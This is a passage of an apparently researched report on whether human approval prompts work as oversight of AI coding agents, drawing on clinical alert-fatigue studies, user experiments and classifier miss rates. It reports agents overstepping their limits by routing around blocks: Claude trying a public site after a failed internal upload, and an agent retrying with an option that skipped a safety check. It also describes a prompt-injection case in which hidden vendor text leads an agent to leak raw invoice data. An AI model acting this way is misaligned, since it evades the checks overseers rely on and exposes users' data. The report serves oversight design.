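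However, users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious harm, and the systems flagged every harmful session. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish the rate of harm across all sessions, including unflagged ones.

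### An independent experiment with everyday tasks

People caught a much larger share of unwanted actions in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who did not work in software, supervised an imaginary assistant that proposed 18 actions during a day of emails, travel and purchases. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond them, such as reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

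The 34 participants who decided on every action refused 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, so they were clearly distinguishing between the two. Their catch rate was over four times that of Anthropic's testers, even though most of the overreach was less serious than a "clearly dangerous" command. The 59.6% figure may understate their care, because not every approval of overreach was a mistake. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that action, they refused 67.6% of the overreach.

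The difference has several likely causes. Yan described every action in plain language, including the person, data or amount of money involved, and people need no expertise to understand what reading private messages means. Participants had also just answered questions about which actions they would want an assistant to take, which may have made them more alert. Overreach made up 39% of the actions, so they saw it often. Anthropic's testers were shown one dangerous command in a whole session, and someone who has approved forty safe commands has little reason to expect the next to be different. Neither experiment had real consequences for the participants, so low stakes alone cannot explain a catch rate as low as 13.6%.

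Yan's experiment also partly fills the gap in the clinical trials, none of which randomly varied the number of alerts. For a second group of 44 participants, a model automatically approved eight of the necessary actions, so they saw 10 prompts instead of 18, including all seven cases of overreach. They refused 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the group that saw every prompt, though the difference could easily be due to chance. If fewer and more relevant prompts improve attention, they should have refused more. They spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds compared with 8, but did not make better decisions.

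This is weak evidence against cutting prompts, because 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes are unlikely to tire anyone. Participants may also have relaxed because they knew a model was checking some of the actions. The result does suggest that any benefit of fewer prompts comes from avoiding long-term fatigue, and so takes time to appear.

A third group of 35 set standing rules for four kinds of action before the day began, choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved 66.8% of the overreach that the assistant asked about. This group refused or blocked only about 40% of the overreach, the lowest share of the three groups. In 56 cases, participants got a prompt about an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details,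 but an approval given mid-task is evidently an uncertain guide to what a person wants.

### What developers say they do

Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one type. This figure is higher because it includes developers who, for example, approve web searches without close review but read everything else carefully.

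Developers who reviewed code carefully did not always review actions carefully. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The confidence interval for the difference includes substantial differences in either direction. A developer who catches errors in code may still miss a dangerous command, because the command may leave no trace in the finished code and she has to judge it before she can see its effects.

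Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who follow the subject may be more willing to admit to approving things without close review. The 65 developers who worked on systems where failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action, which is worrying if it reflects what they do at work.

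Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they were more selective. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. About 77% said they paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% to unexpected requests. If they do this reliably, a 97% approval rate could coexist with a high catch rate, because they would focus on the few prompts that need scrutiny. A third also said they had become less careful over time, and some described clicking through repeated prompts or having too many to review.

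Both surveys depend on people knowing how carefully they read, and a person who clicks by reflex may not notice doing it. The respondents were also unrepresentative. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, bots and people who had answered implausibly fast. The claim that developers check deletions more carefully is hard to reconcile with the finding that testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Planting test prompts in developers' own projects would show whether survey respondents overstate how careful they are or the testers were unusually careless.

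### How oversight changes with experience

Very few researchers have followed the same people as they gained experience with agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) did so for code review in *Habituation at the Gate*. Code review differs from approving an action because the reviewer sees finished work and can usually reject it before it does any damage. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 sets of code changes submitted by agents during about seven months of 2025. The reviewers approved 30.1% in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. They also wrote 22% fewer comments in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first.

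Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern better than a reasonable growth in trust. They note that the reviewers who became more approving were those whose comments fell most. But a reviewer who finds nothing wrong will approve the code and comment less, so this link would appear even if every reviewer was as careful as before. The agents received updates during those months, and the researchers had no measure of whether the code improved. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same period. This is evidence against a general relaxation of standards, but it fits both habituation to agents and better agents.

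Approval rates were also much lower than for permission prompts. Even late in the study, reviewers approved only 37% of agents' code at a given review, while Claude Code's users approved 97% of individual actions. Reviewers were far from approving automatically, and any habit they had formed was weak.

Experienced users of Claude Code rely less on approval prompts but still supervise the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns. Experienced users may have decided that watching the agent and stopping it when necessary was a better use of their time than approving each step. However, people who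 disliked the agent or came to distrust it are less likely to reach their 750th session, which weakens the comparison between new and experienced users.

Users in the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected also supervised the agent actively. They interrupted it in about 4.5% of turns and corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in another 46%. They did this about as often when the agent was writing nearly all the code. Users can therefore refuse few permission prompts and still object often afterwards. This may be sensible for most programming, because developers can easily discard bad code. It offers much less protection against a command that deletes a database or publishes a password, because the damage may be permanent by the time the developer objects.

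## What the clinical evidence implies for the design of AI approval

Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians' acceptance of reminders dropped 30% for each extra reminder per visit. This is the clinical figure most likely to be cited in arguments about approval prompts, but it applies poorly to them. Following a reminder takes extra work, so a doctor who has time to read one may still dismiss it because she has no time to give a recommended vaccine. Approving a prompt usually requires no further work from the user. Drug alerts are a closer match because they warn about an action the clinician has already chosen, but clinicians in the New York study accepted too few of them for it to show any effect of alert volume.

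The clinical findings on repeated alerts, ranking and hard stops apply better to AI approval prompts, but only to the extent that a user supervising an agent resembles a doctor responding to an alert.

### How the two settings differ

| | Drug alert | Approval prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the action | The doctor | The agent |
| What the reviewer knows | The patient, and why she chose the drug | The task, but often not what the command does |
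| How often there is danger | Perhaps a few alerts in 100 | Unknown, probably much less often |
| Whether the action can be undone | The doctor can stop a drug but not take back a dose | Usually for file edits, often not for deletions or leaks |
| Who bears the harm | The patient | The user, and sometimes other people |

Removing an approval prompt is riskier than removing a drug alert, because the action may then run without any person having considered it. When a drug alert is removed, the doctor has still thought about the prescription, and a pharmacist may check it. A hospital's success with fewer alerts is therefore weaker evidence for reducing prompts than it looks.

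Users also know less about the action they are approving than doctors do. A doctor who reads "warfarin" knows what the drug does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of practitioners said they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users also have to pursue their own goals while judging the agent's steps.

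The rarer dangerous prompts are, the less time it is worth spending on each prompt. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, and approving it by mistake would lose the user an eight-hour day. If reading always revealed the danger, it would save her an average of 29 seconds per prompt (28,800 seconds divided by 1,000). If reading revealed it only 17% of the time, it would save about 5 seconds, and skimming might be a sensible choice. The calculation changes when the mistake would expose customers' data or cancel a colleague's job, because a user who skims then saves her own time at somebody else's risk.

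Attackers have no real counterpart in the clinical studies, because no drug interaction is designed to get past a doctor. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks that deliberately tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. A design that works against an agent's accidental mistakes may fail against such attacks.

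### Asking less often

The clinical evidence gives modest support for asking for approval less often. After one children's hospital retired irrelevant alerts, its pharmacists responded to about twice as many of the drug interaction alerts it hadn't changed, as a share of those shown. Prescribers elsewhere improved only slightly or not at all. In Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 prompts did no better than people who saw 18.

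*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards for the same coding agent, one that sends five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that sends five hundred. If each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, the second guard can be less safe. This result comes from a model of a tiring reviewer, not from observing people, and it depends on how quickly the reviewer tires.

An illustrative example gives a sense of the size of the benefit. A session has 100 prompts, one of them for a dangerous action that is equally likely to appear anywhere. The user catches it 17% of the time in the first half and 5% of the time in the second, roughly the rates for Anthropic's testers early in a session and after 50 prompts. Her average catch rate is:

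(17% + 5%) / 2 = 11%

Now suppose a filter cuts the session to 20 prompts, so that she is always in the early part. Her catch rate rises to 17% if the filter never drops the dangerous action. If it drops a share x of dangerous actions, which then run without a prompt, the catch rate is:

17% × (1 − x)

If the filter wrongly drops about 35% of the dangerous actions, the share caught falls back to 11%, the same as with no filter. Even a perfect filter leaves 83% of dangerous actions uncaught, compared with 89% without one.

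The example assumes that attention recovers fully between sessions. If some fatigue builds up over months, as it may have among the UCLA physicians, a lasting cut in prompts could help more than the example suggests. But no plausible recovery from fatigue would raise a 17% catch rate enough to make approval a reliable safeguard, so designers also need to change what users see and which actions depend on their approval.

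### Remembering a decision within narrow limits

Clinicians in New York almost never accepted a drug alert they had already overridden for the same patient, and Ancker and colleagues proposed stopping such repeats. An AI agent could likewise stop asking about a test command that the user has already approved in the same project. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends reusing approvals within explicit limits, because several of an agent's actions may carry out one decision the user has already made.

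The hospital proposal is safe because of its limits. A rule that allows every Python program is more like switching off all interaction alerts for all patients because one alert was irrelevant. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options silently widen what the agent may do. Anthropic's auto mode similarly keeps a user's narrow rules, such as permission to run code formatters, but sets aside those that would let any program run.

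*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had let every action through without a prompt, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. This suggests that asking too often leads some users to give up the protection altogether, though reports of damage can't show how often running without prompts causes it.

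Even a narrow rule can fail if the agent edits a script after the user approves running it, because the same command now does something else. The software should tie the approval to the script's contents and ask again when they change. The user may also have approved the first request without reading it. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since the software would then approve later requests on the basis of a careless click.

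Yan suggests that the software could detect repeated approvals, such as those for messages to one recipient, and offer a rule for that recipient for the user to confirm. This would at least make the rule a separate decision, though users may still avoid making it. In Yan's simulated day, every attempt to read private data went beyond the task, so a rule of "never" would have blocked only unwanted actions, but 10 of 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask".

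### Approving a plan once

Asking a user to approve an AI system's plan raises the question early, when changing course is easy. Doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital accepted far more interaction alerts when the alerts appeared as they chose a drug than when they appeared as the doctors were ready to sign, though other things changed too. Approving one plan can also replace dozens of prompts about single commands.

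An agent may need to explore before it can write a sensible plan, so *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* proposes approval in stages. The user first permits limited exploration. The agent then looks for a plan that needs no further access, and if it can't find one, it requests that access separately.

The main danger is that the agent's later actions fit the words of the plan but not its purpose. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so neither the plan nor the prompt gives her a reason to refuse. To spot the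 problem, she would need to know how the agent made the file.

### Showing what the action will do

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts help with such cases. They assigned each of 80 volunteers to one of four interfaces and asked them to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The simplest interface gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, and the third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but stated their combined consequence in one place, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

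| Interface | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Instructions and consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging that information around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference between the last two interfaces was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. The experiment had only 20 people per interface, and 12 requests are too few to show whether people would keep reading after months of use. Half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had much more reason to be suspicious than a programmer does.

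The fuller prompt took 17 seconds longer than the simplest one. Over 50 prompts that adds about 14 minutes, which few users would tolerate, but over five prompts it adds less than a minute and a half. Asking less often is therefore most useful because it leaves time for better prompts. Hospitals can gain less from this, because doctors already know most of what a fuller alert would contain.

### Ranking by severity

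Ranked alerts worked best at hospitals where the software handled each rank differently. Colours and labels alone seem to have had little effect, so making an AI approval prompt red while keeping the same "approve" button will probably not help much either.

Some agent platforms already offer different kinds of review. The *Singapore Consensus* describes two tiers in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. One asks the user to confirm an action, and the other hands control to her so she can change the details or add information first. It also cites Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person for review. For actions users can easily undo, Yan proposes a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user has cancelled it.

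Developers' preferences are a starting point for the ranks. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

The type of action is a poor guide to severity by itself. Uploading code to a public site may be a serious leak, even if uploading the same code to a team's private store is routine. The software also has to check the destination, which Anthropic says its classifier now does. Experts disagree about the severity of many drug interactions, and companies should expect similar disagreement about commands. An action wrongly ranked as minor will get less scrutiny than it did before.

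### Blocking a few actions outright

The hard stop in Philadelphia changed what clinicians did far more than a pharmacist's phone call did, but it delayed treatment that four patients needed. Wrongly blocking an AI system's command will usually do less harm, because the user can run the command herself. Anthropic relies on this in auto mode, which is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outside destinations. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or type the command herself.

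Blocking suits actions that hardly anyone wants an agent to take. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 61.7% of respondents would never let an agent have sensitive data and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of the machine, but only 23.4% would never allow deletion. Deletion is therefore better suited to a careful prompt than to a block.

The software must also correctly identify what to block. Yan used a language model to sort tools by their consequences and simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered and stopped 4% that they should have left alone.

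Agents can also find another way to get the same result. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, after a deployment failed a safety check, an agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Blocking one command is therefore weak protection unless the software also covers other commands with the same effect.

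### Letting an automated reviewer handle the routine

When Anthropic first described auto mode, its classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged.

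The classifier works in two stages. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The second stage rechecks the flagged actions and releases nearly all of the ordinary ones, which reduces interruptions but also lets some overreaching actions through.

Sending the released actions to the user would add many prompts but little protection. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous and these error rates hold. The second stage would release about 810 ordinary actions and one dangerous one. A user with a 17% catch rate would have to answer about 810 prompts for a 17% chance of catching the dangerous action.

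Sending the blocked actions to the user for approval would be worse. The classifier would block about 8 dangerous actions and 40 ordinary ones, and a user who caught only 17% of the dangerous ones would let nearly 7 of the 8 go ahead. She might do much better when one prompt in six is dangerous, as people did in the experiments where danger was more frequent, but the designer would be relying on that improvement. Anthropic's auto mode instead returns the refusal to the agent, which looks for a safer way to proceed and may ask the user. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to manual approval.

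In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one case, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), which did not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. This kind of error is also the main weakness of remembered approvals, so a system with a classifier still needs clear limits on what each approval covers.

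Miss rates also vary greatly with the test. The classifier missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data and 11% of the commands in the tester experiment. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently stress-tested it in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that external testing found a miss rate as high as 81%, with 36.8% of actions outside the classifier's scope. Some of those actions may be edits inside the project, which Anthropic's design lets skip the classifier because users can review and reverse them. Because no single miss rate describes the system, a company should test it on the kinds of action its own agents take.

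Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes by hand is sound, but it works only if the review is careful. Careful review is much easier for a person who sees three such requests a week, each with its consequences explained, than for one who has to pick them out of hundreds of ordinary prompts.

### Measuring whether approval works

Hospitals spent years collecting override rates, which could not show how many mistakes clinicians made. Companies that build agents can measure users' mistakes by adding test prompts for dangerous actions to ordinary sessions and telling users afterwards which prompts were tests. They should report the share of test prompts that users refuse, along with the share of ordinary actions they approve, because a user who refused everything would also pass every test.

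Detecting a difference takes a fair number of these prompts. For an 80% chance of telling catch rates p₁ and p₂ apart at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each condition is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 17% and 5%, this gives:

n = 7.84 × (0.141 + 0.048) / 0.0144 ≈ 103

So each condition needs about 100 planted prompts, preferably one per person. If each person answers five, and each person's answers are moderately correlated (0.2), the number rises to about 185. Telling 17% from 14% would take about 2,300 prompts per condition. A large company could manage that, but a team of 20 programmers could detect only large differences.

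Planting test prompts too often would change the behaviour they are meant to measure, since people look harder when danger is common. If one prompt in 500 is a test, 100 tests require 50,000 prompts, or 1,000 sessions of 50 prompts each. Users should know that tests occur, and knowing this may make them more careful. That would be welcome, but nobody should then use the results to describe users who have never been tested.

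To measure fatigue, the software should choose the position of each test at random before the session begins. But a test planned for the 80th prompt will appear only in sessions that last that long, so the late results come from people who work long sessions. Comparing each person's early and late answers would largely solve this problem.

Response times are a useful addition but, as with clinical alerts, they mainly show when a user cannot have read a prompt.

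### The case for frequent prompts

Prompts also give users a chance to steer, which a catch rate does not measure. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% interrupted or redirected agents while they worked, and 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. Some of them may be far more careful than the average tester. Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully reviews every action, moving to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

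Steering does not require a prompt for every command, though. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% wanted the agent to pause when its instructions were ambiguous, which is when a question is most likely to change what it does next. Users can also steer by watching the agent work and stopping it. Frequent prompts make the most sense for users learning how a new agent behaves, who should be able to keep them.

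Prompts can also leave a record of who allowed what. Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they logged or audited agents' actions, so for many teams a prompt may be the only time anyone looks at an action. But software can record every action without interrupting anybody, and approvals given without reading the prompts are poor evidence of consent. Some clinicians' typed reasons for overriding alerts had the same weakness.

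The argument that approval prompts act as a deterrent is harder to assess. A user who has to take responsibility for a deletion may reconsider asking for it, and an attacker may avoid a step that a person will see. None of these studies measured either effect. Yan found that people felt equally in control under all three permission systems, although they stopped much less overreach under one of them, so a user's sense of control is not evidence that the prompts protect her.
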